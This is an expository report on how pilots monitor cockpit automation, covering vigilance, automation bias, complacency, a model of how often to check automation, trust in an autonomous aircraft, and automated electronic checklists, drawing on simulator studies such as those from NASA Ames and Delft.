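The vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss more rare events the longer one watches for them. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s while working for the Royal Air Force, which needed to know how long radar operators could watch effectively. His observers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, and had to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour.

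Wickens and Kessel's results do not depend on this effect. Their trials lasted two and a half minutes, with a failure about every 30 seconds. The participants were fresh and had good reason to expect failures, so the experiments probably overstate how well a person would monitor several hours into a flight on which nothing has gone wrong.

According to Gawron, people stay better at detecting signals when the signals are frequent, intense and long. Loud noise, stimulants and even the threat of an electric shock also help, which suggests that low arousal is part of the problem. An unexpected mode change is a rare signal, and the box that marks it is small and appears only briefly. But unlike in Mackworth's dial task, other tasks such as radio calls and fuel checks interrupt the pilot's watch. The decrement on a flight deck could therefore be smaller than in the laboratory or take a different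 form, with the pilot alert but busy elsewhere when the mode changes.

A study from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025), tested whether giving pilots a little more to do keeps them alert in cruise. Twenty-four cadet pilots each flew an A320 simulator three times: once fully automated, once with the autothrust disengaged, and once by hand. The researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG) and measured reaction times. With the autothrust off, the EEG indicated more awareness and concentration and less drowsiness than in the fully automated flight. The cadets also reacted significantly faster, and their mental workload did not rise significantly.

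This supports partial automation as a way to keep a pilot engaged, with some reservations. The rise in workload was not statistically significant, but with only 24 participants it may still be real. Cadets may also find thrust control more absorbing than a captain with twenty years' experience does. A faster reaction does not show that a pilot would notice the autopilot changing mode. A pilot who sets the thrust has a new reason to look at the speed, but may or may not look at the annunciator as a result. The pilot could also make a new mistake by letting the speed drift.

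### What pilots think about while the automation flies

Manufacturers and instructors have long hoped that automation would free pilots to think ahead. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of California, Santa Barbara tested whether it does by asking pilots what they were thinking about. Nine captains and nine first officers flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a full simulator. All were active Boeing 747-400 pilots, with about 11,000 flying hours on average. They had to cross one point at 16,000 feet and a later one at 6,000 feet and 250 knots.

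The pilots chose how much automation to use. At the higher level, a function called VNAV (vertical navigation) calculated when to descend and how to meet both restrictions. At the lower level, the pilot did this planning, then dialled in each altitude and speed. At both levels, the automation steered the aircraft along the route. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked what the pilot was thinking about, and the pilot chose one of three categories: the task at hand, something else about the flight such as planning ahead, or something unrelated to the flight, such as dinner. The 18 pilots gave 144 answers.

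| Situation when asked | Number of answers | Task at hand | Other flight-related thought | Unrelated thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level of automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Higher level of automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing a restriction | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting a restriction | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Operating the automation's controls | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
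| Hands off those controls | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

With more automation, pilots thought less about the immediate task and much more about the rest of the flight, and they were no more likely to think about unrelated things. But at either level of automation, unrelated thoughts were more common when the flight was meeting its restrictions, at 21 percent compared with 7 percent when it was not. Planning and similar thoughts also rose, from 43 to 53 percent, though that difference could be due to chance. So when the automation ran well, pilots spent some of the attention it had freed on the flight and some on other things.

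The usual remedy, making automation work better, reduces surprises but also creates more of the conditions in which pilots' thoughts wander. The last row of the table matters most for unrequested actions, which occur without a pilot's command and often with nobody's hand on the panel. In that situation, a quarter of the answers concerned something other than the flight.

The experiment does not show that mind wandering made pilots miss anything. The researchers did not test what the pilots knew about their situation because they feared this would reveal the study's purpose. The pilots may also have let their minds wander because they had checked that all was well, which would be sensible. Only 24 answers came from the lower level of automation, and since the pilots chose the level themselves, they may have used less automation when the flight was already demanding. The experiment probably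 understates mind wandering, because the pilots flew a short, busy arrival and knew that someone was evaluating them. A long night in cruise would give their minds far more opportunity to wander.

### Losing the sense of having acted

The sense of agency is the experience of having caused an action and its effects, which is separate from knowing that one's body moved. In their review of control in supervision tasks, Berberian and colleagues describe how the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield made conscious patients move by stimulating their exposed brains. The patients knew they had moved, but said that they had not done it and that Penfield had "pulled it out" of them. A pilot whose aircraft turns under an autopilot may be in a slightly similar position, responsible for a manoeuvre that does not feel like their own.

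Researchers can measure agency by asking people how much control they felt, but people may report what they know rather than what they felt. A less direct method uses an effect called intentional binding: people perceive the interval between a movement and the event that follows it as shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary. An experimenter can therefore ask people to estimate the interval and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

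Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods in a simulated flying task. Their 13 participants worked at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and had no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. Each watched an aircraft follow a route on a navigation display until another aircraft appeared in its path and the system marked it with a red circle. The participant or the system then had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and engage it with a button. A green light and a short sound signalled that the heading was engaged. After a delay, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict.

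The automation detected the conflict in all four conditions. They differed in who did the rest.

| Condition | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Automation | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and entry | Automation | Automation | Person |
| Full automatic control | Automation | Automation | Automation |

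Participants completed nine trials in each condition, in blocks whose order varied. After each trial, they estimated the delay between engagement and message on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. The real delay was always 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, though the experimenters had told them it could be almost anything up to 3 seconds. At the end of each block, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the avoidance manoeuvre, from 0 (no involvement) to 3 (strong involvement).

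With each step up in automation, participants estimated longer delays and gave lower ratings of causation. The two measures were strongly negatively correlated within individual participants (average −0.84), although each correlation was calculated from only four points. The effect on time estimates appeared at the two longer delays but not at 750 milliseconds. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that depends on the task, so an effect that comes unusually soon may fall outside it. They proposed this explanation after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested separately.

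In the fully automatic condition, participants pressed no key, so they judged the delay from the green light and sound. This complicates comparison with the other conditions, because timing an interval from a light may differ from timing it from one's own finger movement, regardless of any change in the sense of agency. But the estimates also lengthened across the three conditions in which participants pressed the key. The physical act was the same in all three and only the preceding work changed, so the missing keypress cannot account for the whole result. Part of feeling responsible for an action seems to come from having chosen it. In the cockpit, a pilot who approves a turn that the automation worked out may feel less responsible for it than one who selected the heading, even though both gave the final command.

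*Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021) reports a similar gradient in an online experiment with 180 people recruited through a university's student mailing list. One group pressed a key whenever they liked to produce a tone, another pressed it after a prompt from the computer, and for a third the computer triggered the tone. When participants then reproduced the interval before the tone, the first group made it 29 milliseconds too short on average, the second 31 too long and the third 84 too long. Even a prompt seems to weaken the sense of agency somewhat. Participants also had to remember either two or eight letters. The harder memory task lengthened the reproduced interval only for the group that acted on a prompt, from almost no error to about 60 milliseconds too long. The groups differed by around a tenth of a second or less, while individual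 responses varied by several times that, so the method can compare designs but could hardly measure one pilot's sense of agency at a given moment.

Neither experiment establishes that a weaker sense of agency makes people worse supervisors, and Berberian and colleagues left the link with performance to future research. A participant who reported little involvement in a fully automatic manoeuvre was correct, and knowing that the autopilot made the turn is not obviously unsafe. It is plausible that people who do not feel they are acting may also attend less to the results, and this concern has led designers to consider having the automation announce its next action. The time estimates do not demonstrate this loss of attention.

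The sense of agency can also be too strong. The review describes an experiment in which people typed random letters without seeing the screen, having earlier seen the word "deer". When later asked whether they had written various words, they rated "deer" higher than the others, though nobody had typed it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that we feel we caused an event when we thought of it beforehand, the event matches the thought, and no other cause seems likely. By this account, a pilot should feel more agency for an altitude capture, which the pilot expected and wanted, than for the sudden thrust of alpha floor. A captain who has been thinking "descend now" might even feel that a command caused a descent when nobody gave one. This report cites no experiment that tested this with pilots, but it would be a reason for them to check the annunciator even when the aircraft is doing what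 they had in mind.

### When automation frees attention

The evidence in favour of watching comes from a more realistic task than the cursor experiments used. Gawron reports that Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with no outside visibility. The pilots flew the whole approach by hand, left it all to the autopilot, or controlled either the lateral or the vertical axis and left the other to the autopilot. They took longer to detect failures on an axis they were flying themselves than on one the autopilot was flying, and they missed failures only on an axis they were flying.

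Wickens and Kessel attribute the difference from their own results largely to the kind of failure. Ephrath's failures gradually moved the aircraft off its path. A pilot can correct this without learning a new way of handling the aircraft, so the pilot gets little information through the controls, while the effort of flying takes attention away from the instruments. In the cursor task, the failure changed the handling itself. In 1981 Rouse, whom Gawron cites, gave the rule that controlling helps a person detect a failure if it provides cues to the failure and the workload is low enough for the person to use them, and otherwise only takes attention away from detection.

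By this rule, hand-flying should help a pilot detect ice or a control problem if the pilot's other workload is light. It should help less with a wrong altitude in the flight management computer, because the controls feel the same at any altitude. On a difficult approach in poor weather with a busy radio, letting the autopilot fly the path may give the pilot the best chance of noticing a developing fault.

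The benefit also depends on what else the pilot has to do. In a 1980 experiment that Gawron describes, Wickens and Kessel gave people a second task while they looked for failures. Mental arithmetic made people who were monitoring worse at detecting failures, but a second tracking task did not. For people who were steering, the tracking task did more harm. Automation had moved the load from the hands to perception and thought. Much of the work left to an airline pilot in an automated cockpit, such as replanning a descent or understanding a revised clearance, is the kind that interfered with monitoring.

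*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, a 2024 simulator study by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, found both a clear benefit from automation and a possible cost, also under high workload. In the study, 28 people who were not pilots identified ships from a surveillance aircraft flown by an automated pilot. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within their range. A basic version of the automated pilot followed a search pattern, and the participant had to redirect the aircraft around these zones. A more proactive version avoided the zones itself by making the smallest change to its planned control input that would keep the aircraft outside all of them.

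With few ships, both versions kept damage negligible. With many ships, the proactive version greatly reduced damage and made results more consistent across participants, though missions took longer. But with many ships, only 44.4 percent of participants correctly answered a question about their situation when using the proactive version, compared with 70.3 percent when using the basic one. With few ships, results on this question did not differ between versions.

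The awareness result is weaker than the gap suggests. In the busy condition, participants had to say how many red targets had appeared if they had used the basic version, and pick the least populated quarter of the search area if they had used the proactive version. One question may have been harder. The gap is about seven people, and Agbeyibor and colleagues give no significance test for it. The eye-tracking data do not suggest that participants stopped looking, since they spent about as much time looking at the control station with either version. They may have looked at the same display for different purposes, classifying ships without following where the aircraft was going.

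The proactive version's failures are more direct evidence that participants did not always keep track of the aircraft. When ships crowded together, the software sometimes could not find a control input that satisfied all its limits. It gave no warning and continued toward a danger zone, so participants had to notice the course and redirect the aircraft, which some did not do. Agbeyibor and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance, in which people leave a system unchecked because it usually works.

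## Why reliable automation is checked less

Researchers call this kind of over-reliance complacency: checking the automation less often than its actual risk of failure warrants. To show that a pilot is complacent, a researcher has to know both how often the pilot checks and how often the pilot should. Eye-tracking or a count of missed failures can roughly indicate how often the pilot checks. How often the pilot should check depends on how much time and attention a check takes and how much harm a missed failure could do, so it can't be determined from a detection score alone.

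### Attention shared between tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. They tested 40 people on a PC-based flight simulation. Participants did a manual tracking task and managed fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine caught only some of these, so participants had to watch for the rest. Its reliability, the share of malfunctions it caught, either stayed constant at a low or high level or alternated between the two every ten minutes.

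After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed than people using automation whose reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected malfunctions very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

Fading vigilance does not explain this pattern well, since people with only one thing to watch should have suffered from it most. They could evidently spot a malfunction when they had nothing else to do. With two manual tasks competing for their attention, they seem to have given less of it to the task that the automation was covering. (The experiment measured detections rather than glances, so this is an inference.)

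The study compared constant reliability with changing reliability, and some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so the result is not specifically about highly reliable automation, though it is often read that way. A likely explanation is that people settle into a way of dividing their attention and revise it only when something changes. An airliner's autopilot is both very reliable and very consistent, so pilots have little reason to revise how they divide their attention.

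In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Practice may not help pilots because most of it consists of flights on which checking finds nothing wrong.

### How often is often enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the concept of complacency in 2000. They argued that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals, according to *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on the use of the term in safety investigations. In their view, someone who rarely checks a reliable system may be right to do so and may still miss a failure. Calling a person complacent requires comparing their checking with a standard of correct checking.

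A simple model illustrates what such a standard could look like. Suppose a pilot checks an automated system every T hours. Each check carries a penalty c, because it takes attention from other work. The system fails at random, λ times per hour on average, and an undetected failure carries a penalty L for each hour it lasts.

Checking then costs c/T per hour. A failure is equally likely at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts for T/2 before the pilot finds it, and costs LT/2. With λ failures per hour, the two costs add up to:

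`cost per hour = c/T + λLT/2`

Checking more often increases the first term and reduces the second. To find the cheapest interval, set the derivative, −c/T² + λL/2, to zero and solve for T:

`T = √(2c/(λL))`

The table uses c = 1 and L = 500. These numbers are only for illustration.

| Failures per hour (λ) | Best interval (T) | Average delay in finding a failure | Average loss per failure | Total cost per hour |
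|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 50 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 38 minutes | 19 minutes | 158 | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 500 | 1 |

When the automation becomes a hundred times more reliable, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. The pilot in the bottom row takes an hour on average to find a failure, and each failure does ten times as much damage as in the top row. The overall loss is still only a tenth as large. An experimenter who scored only detection speed would conclude that this pilot had become a worse monitor.

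How much a check disrupts other tasks also depends on the pilot's workload. If a runway change and a busy radio make each glance four times as disruptive, the best interval between checks doubles. Missing more failures when they have other tasks therefore does not by itself prove that people are complacent. In the 1993 experiment, people whose automation alternated in reliability had the same other tasks as the constant-reliability group but detected more failures, so the constant-reliability group could have done better. Whether they should have depends on how much the extra monitoring would have worsened their tracking and fuel management.

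The model's least realistic assumption for a cockpit is that a failure does harm at a steady rate. If an autopilot stops holding the path just before landing, the crew may have only seconds to respond. Suppose instead that the pilot has to find a failure within a time D, or else suffer one large loss K. If the checks are further apart than D, the pilot finds only a fraction D/T of failures in time, and the cost becomes:

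`cost per hour = c/T + λK(1 − D/T) = λK + (c − λKD)/T`

If λKD is larger than c, shortening the interval lowers the cost until T equals D. Checking more often than that has no benefit because the pilot already finds every failure in time. If λKD is smaller than c, each check adds more cost than it prevents, so the cost is lowest if the pilot never checks.

If a failure must be caught within one minute and missing it means a loss of 100,000, the pilot should look every minute whether the automation fails 0.1 or 0.001 times per hour. This interval changes only when the rate drops below 0.0006 per hour, or about one failure in 1,700 hours. A pilot who looked every two hours, the interval from the table, would catch fewer than one in a hundred of these failures in time. No crew can check everything once a minute, so protection against such failures has to come mainly from alerts or fault-tolerant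 equipment.

A deadline may also explain a result that seems to contradict the first formula. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. They found that the best strategy should be the same whatever the automation's reliability. When they applied the model to data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this improvement inconsistent with complacency. Poor monitoring caused by growing trust would be expected to get worse with experience. These participants seem to have monitored poorly, perhaps because they were still learning the task.

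Both versions of the illustration assume that the pilot knows the failure rate, λ. Small errors in estimating it matter little. In the first version, a pilot who underestimates λ by a factor of four checks half as often as is best, which raises the total cost by 25 percent. Large errors are more serious, especially when the pilot trusts the automation too much. A pilot who checks every two hours when every 12 minutes would be best raises the cost from 10 to 50.5 per hour. One who checks every 12 minutes when every two hours would be best raises it from 1 to about 5. The cost rises about fivefold in both cases, but the increase is about ten times larger for the pilot who trusts too much.

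Pilots may be especially likely to underestimate λ for actions they did not request, because equipment failure is only part of what can go wrong. An altitude capture can work perfectly and still level the aircraft at an altitude that someone entered by mistake. The relevant rate for monitoring is how often the automation does something the crew does not want, including when it correctly executes a wrong entry. A pilot who has never seen the capture function fail may therefore misjudge how often to check it, even with a good estimate of its reliability.

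The model also treats every check as perfect, although the pilots in the 747 study sometimes looked at a mode entry without taking in what it meant. Imperfect checks take as much effort as perfect ones but find fewer failures.

### When a prompt replaces the search

Pilots can also rely too heavily on automated alerts and instructions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues define automation bias as errors that result from using automated cues as a shortcut in place of a careful search for information. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it, or despite contradictory information. For example, a crew makes an omission error if it overlooks falling oil pressure because no alert has sounded. It makes a commission error if it shuts down a healthy engine because of a false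 fire warning, while the engine's other indications are normal.

Omission errors overlap with complacency, and researchers do not always separate the two in the same way. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, associate automation bias with wrong advice and complacency with missing advice. The boundary matters less than what the person has to do. A person given wrong advice has a message to check, but when advice is missing, they have to look without a prompt.

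If people miss unannounced problems only because watching is hard, they should miss as many without an automated aid. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka describes a test of this with 80 undergraduates. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and reset gauges that entered a red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

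The session lasted a little over an hour and included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
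| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People with an aid missed 41 percent of the six events the aid did not announce, while people without one missed 3 percent of the same events. Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one participant followed none.

Participants still did better overall with the aid. They gained about 11 correct responses on the events it handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 it mishandled. If the gain and loss per event stayed the same, the aid would stop being worthwhile once it mishandled about a fifth of events. But this calculation gives every event equal weight. On an airliner, a single wrong engine shutdown could outweigh many prompt responses to routine events.

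Participants made these errors even though they rated the aid as less reliable than it was. On average, they estimated that it announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent, and they also underestimated how often its instructions were right. If they had acted on those estimates, they would have checked it more than necessary. They gave the estimates after the session, when they may have remembered the aid's mistakes more clearly than its successes. Even so, the result fits the idea that people can know a system is unreliable and still not check it, because the joystick task occupies them and the prompts are convenient.

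These were students with about ten minutes of practice. Mosier and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with electronic displays in simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly improve their checking. But pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation against other sources, and made fewer errors. The researchers found this difference only when they looked back through the data, and it does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may do both. The results do suggest that an airline cannot create this attitude just by telling pilots that it will hold them responsible.

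Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that training people about the bias reduced commission errors, though not omission errors. A plausible reason is that a wrong instruction gives trained people an occasion to remember to check the gauge first, while silent automation gives them no reminder. If so, training would help less with unrequested mode changes, which often happen without any instruction for the pilot to question.

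Pilots in the Mosier study were also likely to wrongly remember that cues they expected had been present. A pilot who shut down an engine might sincerely recall a supporting indication that never appeared. Pilots' own accounts of how carefully they check may therefore be unreliable.

### How trust changes with experience

Such accounts can still show what pilots are trying to do. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010), a Flight Safety Foundation article, describes a survey of 273 pilots of highly automated aircraft at one major airline. Over three-quarters had flown their current type for more than two years. Many described deliberate ways of staying suspicious of the automation. One treated it like a bad co-pilot whenever it changed modes, and another assumed that every altitude capture would fail. Others said the modes aloud, or descended in a simpler mode that needed more of their attention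 than the flight management computer's automatic descent.

Bhana argues that mistrust directs pilots' attention toward the automation, while trust would let it go elsewhere. Mistrust is sensible if the pilot is unsure of the failure rate, since too much suspicion was the less serious mistake in the illustration. But it may be hard to sustain. A pilot who expects the next capture to fail will be wrong on almost every flight, and after several hundred normal captures may still say that they expect a failure but no longer check for one.

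The survey shows that experienced pilots use these strategies and that many worked them out independently of their training. Nobody observed the pilots, so the survey can't show whether they check more or catch more errors. One respondent, who evaluates other crews for the airline, said that most of the pilots he flew with did not back up the automation with raw data, the basic readings a pilot can use to verify its guidance. Another said that some pilots were very good at cross-checking and others did not do it at all. People may describe their own habits more generously than other people's, or the pilots who wrote about checking may be the ones who do it.

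A single survey cannot show how a person's trust develops, even if the answers are accurate. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this development over about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023, described in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*. The aircraft was a small two-seater that could taxi, take off, fly a route and land using an autonomous system from the Canadian company Ribbit. A safety pilot on board or a remote pilot on the ground could take over.

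The researchers distinguish trust from a trust threshold, the amount of trust a person requires before leaving the system in control. When the threshold rises above the trust, the person intervenes. Two test pilots and three test engineers estimated both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, with these results:

- During taxi, the threshold was low because the aircraft moved slowly. Pilots sometimes took over anyway, out of impatience with the system's gentle acceleration and braking.
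- During take-off, the threshold rose with speed, and the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch. A sudden nose-down movement just after lift-off reduced trust even if it was safe.
- In cruise, trust grew slowly as the system kept flying more smoothly and precisely than the pilot, then settled at a higher level.
- During landing, the threshold rose fastest and reached its highest values.

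A rising threshold near the ground is roughly what pilots should have under the checking model, because a failure there does more harm. The taxi result suggests that pilots don't always take over because they consider the system unsafe. Wang and colleagues also think that experience with ordinary autopilots probably raised the participants' trust before they had used the new system. That trust would be based on the record of different equipment, which may fail in different ways.

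The pilots' trust also depended on more than performance. Some tests required deliberate, roller-coaster-like oscillations to measure how the aircraft responded. The pilots accepted larger and faster oscillations when they were flying than when the system was, although they knew the system had finer control, possibly because they felt more in control of movements they made themselves.

The study suggests how trust might change during a flight but does not establish that it does. The five participants estimated trust only afterwards, from cockpit videos and flight data, using clues such as when the pilot had disconnected the system. Estimates based partly on disconnections are bound to agree with them, so they cannot be used to test whether low trust causes a pilot to disconnect. Five of the seven researchers also work for Ribbit. The participants were professionals testing a prototype, so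 they had more reason to watch it closely than an airline crew has to watch an autopilot it uses every day.

Pilots' trust in automation grows during cruise, but a long run without failures reveals less about the failure rate than it seems to. If a system fails once in 100 hours on average, a pilot still has a 37 percent chance of flying 100 hours without seeing a failure. If it fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance is 90 percent. A failure-free 100 hours is therefore compatible with both rates, but in the earlier table the first rate requires a check every 38 minutes and the second a check every two hours.

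## Checklists that run themselves

Pilots tend to look less at equipment that has always worked. A checklist counteracts this by directing them to particular switches and instruments whether or not they expect trouble there. Researchers have built a checklist that the aircraft largely carries out by itself. The aircraft sets the switches sooner, but the crew no longer has to look at each system.

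The two main kinds of airline checklist are normal checklists, for routine phases of flight such as the approach, and non-normal checklists, for failures. A non-normal checklist leads the crew through isolating the faulty system, restoring what they can and avoiding further hazards. The new designs concentrate on failures because those checklists can be long and are needed when the crew is already busy. *Quantifying automatable checklist items on a commercial flightdeck* (Reitsma, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Qantas Flight 32, whose crew of five needed over 50 minutes to complete the initial procedures after an engine broke apart. It also cites research in which checklists during system failures took a single pilot 20 minutes and a crew of two 3 minutes.

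### From paper to a start button

With a paper checklist, the crew finds the right page, reads and carries out each item, and keeps track of their place. After an interruption, they may skip an item or a whole list. Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, analysed two decades of airline accidents for Boeing and argued that electronic checklists reduce or eliminate several errors of this kind.

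An electronic checklist is a cockpit display that tracks which steps are complete. The aircraft can sense whether some steps, called closed-loop items, have been done, often from the position of a switch. The pilot has to tick off the others, called open-loop items, such as looking out of the window to check the wing, which no sensor can detect. One design, similar to the one on Airbus aircraft, shows only the current step, so pilots are less likely to lose their place but see less of what is coming. In the most automated design, the machine also moves the switches.

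| Type of checklist | Who finds the right list | Who keeps the place | Who moves the switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| Electronic, with sensing | Aircraft, if it detects the failure | Aircraft, for closed-loop items | Pilot |
| Current step only | Aircraft, if it detects the failure | Aircraft, which hides the other steps | Pilot |
| Automated | Aircraft, if it detects the failure | Aircraft | Aircraft, for the items the designer allows |

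*A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks* (Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) compares this progression with the four stages of automation. The Boeing 787's electronic checklist already gathers the data, interprets them and selects a procedure, so only the action is still manual. Automating the action removes the last stage at which the pilot has to touch the systems, and therefore look at them, even though it seems a small addition to a process that is already mostly automated.

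### What pilots gain from doing the steps

In *Cockpit Checklists*, Degani and Wiener describe what a checklist does for a crew besides getting the switches into the right positions. It leads the pilots' eyes and hands across the panels in a sensible order and gives them a standard way to verify the aircraft's state when they are tired or under stress. It also divides the work between them, lets each check the other and keeps both informed. Degani and Wiener drew on a field study of 42 crews at one US airline, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Study Reports on Accidents Caused by Improper Checklist Use* (1991).

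The Boeing 737 checklist for a wing-body overheat shows how this could work during a failure. The warning means hot engine air is leaking from a duct. The pilot closes a valve to separate the left and right sides of the system, then checks which of two warning lights is on. If the right-side light is on, the pilot switches off the right air-conditioning pack and the air supply from the right engine. The checklist includes a note that the remaining pack will now increase its flow.

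By the end of a leak checklist done by hand, the pilot has worked out which side the leak is on and knows why the air conditioning sounds different. The other pilot has seen them reach for the overhead panel and may have asked about it. If a machine did the same steps, it would set the switches the same way, but neither pilot would learn any of this unless a display showed it.

Degani and Wiener's field study covered normal checklists, so applying their account to failures is an extrapolation. It seems a reasonable one, since a crew dealing with a rare fault has more to learn from the panel than a crew setting up a routine approach. It is less clear how much crews learn from moving the switches, because a pilot can follow a list quickly and mechanically. Reitsma and colleagues make a similar point in favour of automation. They argue that airlines expect pilots to follow the procedure almost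 like a machine, which wastes the creativity and intuition that pilots could apply to planning the rest of the flight.

### Crews who believed the list

A checklist that senses whether items are done can weaken a crew's checking, even when the pilots still move every switch. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) compared two designs, with paper as a control, using twelve crews from one large airline in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. One design required the crew to acknowledge each item by hand, even though the system could sense it. The other marked items complete without acknowledgement. The researchers warned that when a checklist is meant to act as a second monitor of the crew's work, the crew may leave the monitoring to it.

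Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, used a simulated flight in which crews had to deal with an engine shutdown to study how checklists that run themselves affect decisions. They concluded that these checklists encourage crews to rely on the state the checklist displays rather than on the system itself. This reliance is an instance of automation bias. Crews then gather less information, which may lead to dangerous errors. Doing the steps from memory carried a similar risk. In both cases, the procedure becomes so automatic that nothing prompts the crew to ask whether it fits the situation.

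Few of the twelve crews used each of the three kinds of checklist, so the experiment cannot show how often such errors would occur. But the participants were airline pilots working as crews, and the error has a clear cause. A checklist can mark "valve switch: closed" as complete because the switch has moved, even though the valve itself is stuck open. A pilot who reads the checklist instead of the pressure gauge may not notice the problem, which the gauge would show.

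Requiring an acknowledgement does not ensure that pilots check each step, because they can press the button without looking at anything else. But it does create a moment when a careful pilot would look. A checklist that both moves the switches and marks the steps complete removes that moment for every step it runs.

### How much of the list a machine could run

Reitsma and colleagues went through a Boeing 737-800 handbook line by line to estimate how much of this work a machine could take over. They counted 1,626 items in 159 checklists, 137 of them for failures.

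They ruled out automating anything that significantly affects how the aircraft flies, such as thrust, flaps, landing gear, speed brakes and trim. Some of these would be easy to automate, but the pilot has to take over when the autopilot can't handle a situation, and needs to know the aircraft's basic configuration at that moment. They accepted steps that manage hydraulics, electricity, fuel or air supply, because these systems usually have backups and well-defined procedures. They also accepted choices that can be settled with a sensor, such as whether a light is on.

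| Kind of item | Number |
|---|---|
| Actions a machine could carry out | 411 |
| Choices a sensor could settle | 175 |
| Instructions to go to another list | 40 |
| Instructions to wait | 10 |
| All automatable items | 636 (39%) |

By their figures, the average checklist would shrink from 6.5 items to 4. (Dividing 1,626 items by 159 lists gives about ten, so they must have calculated 6.5 in some other way. The share of items that remains, about 61 percent, matches their total.) Of the remaining items, 55 percent give information and the rest require a manual action.

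Some of the information in a checklist is more important than the switch settings. If the air supply from an engine overheats and shuts off, the 737's checklist has the pilot turn off the wing anti-ice and press a reset switch. If the warning light stays on, the pilot turns off the pack on that side and must then avoid icing conditions in which the wings would need protection. A machine could do all the switching in seconds, but the last instruction affects the route for the rest of the flight. A crew that misses it could fly a correctly configured aircraft into icing conditions it can no longer handle.

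Reitsma and colleagues suggest that automation would make some notes superfluous, including those on how a system will behave after a step. They also say that designers should assess this critically, since such notes seem to be there to prevent surprises. For example, a pilot who has just switched off one pack could perhaps do without the note about increased flow from the remaining pack. The pilot needs that note more when automation switches off the pack, because the airflow then changes without any action by the pilot.

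### The Delft automated checklist

Linskens, Reitsma and their colleagues at Delft University of Technology built a working version. It divides the items as follows.

| Kind of item | Who completes it | Does it appear on the short list? |
|---|---|---|
| A switch the aircraft can sense | Automation | No |
| A choice that sensors can settle | Automation | No |
| A timer or calculation | Automation | Only the time left or the result |
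| An action both pilots must confirm | Pilot | Yes |
| A guarded switch or irreversible action | Pilot | Yes |
| A step the aircraft cannot sense | Pilot | Yes |
| A condition, objective or note | Nobody, as it only informs | Yes |
| A step deferred to a later normal checklist | Pilot, later | No |

The Delft team left to the crew every guarded switch, which has a cover that the pilot must lift first, and every action that both pilots must agree on, such as disconnecting a generator from its engine. Some of these actions cannot be undone until mechanics work on the aircraft. Leaving these actions to the crew keeps the pilots involved where a mistake would do the most harm, but the machine does all the easy steps beforehand. A pilot who reaches a guarded switch after the machine has completed six steps has had less practice in the preceding minute at connecting the panel with the fault.

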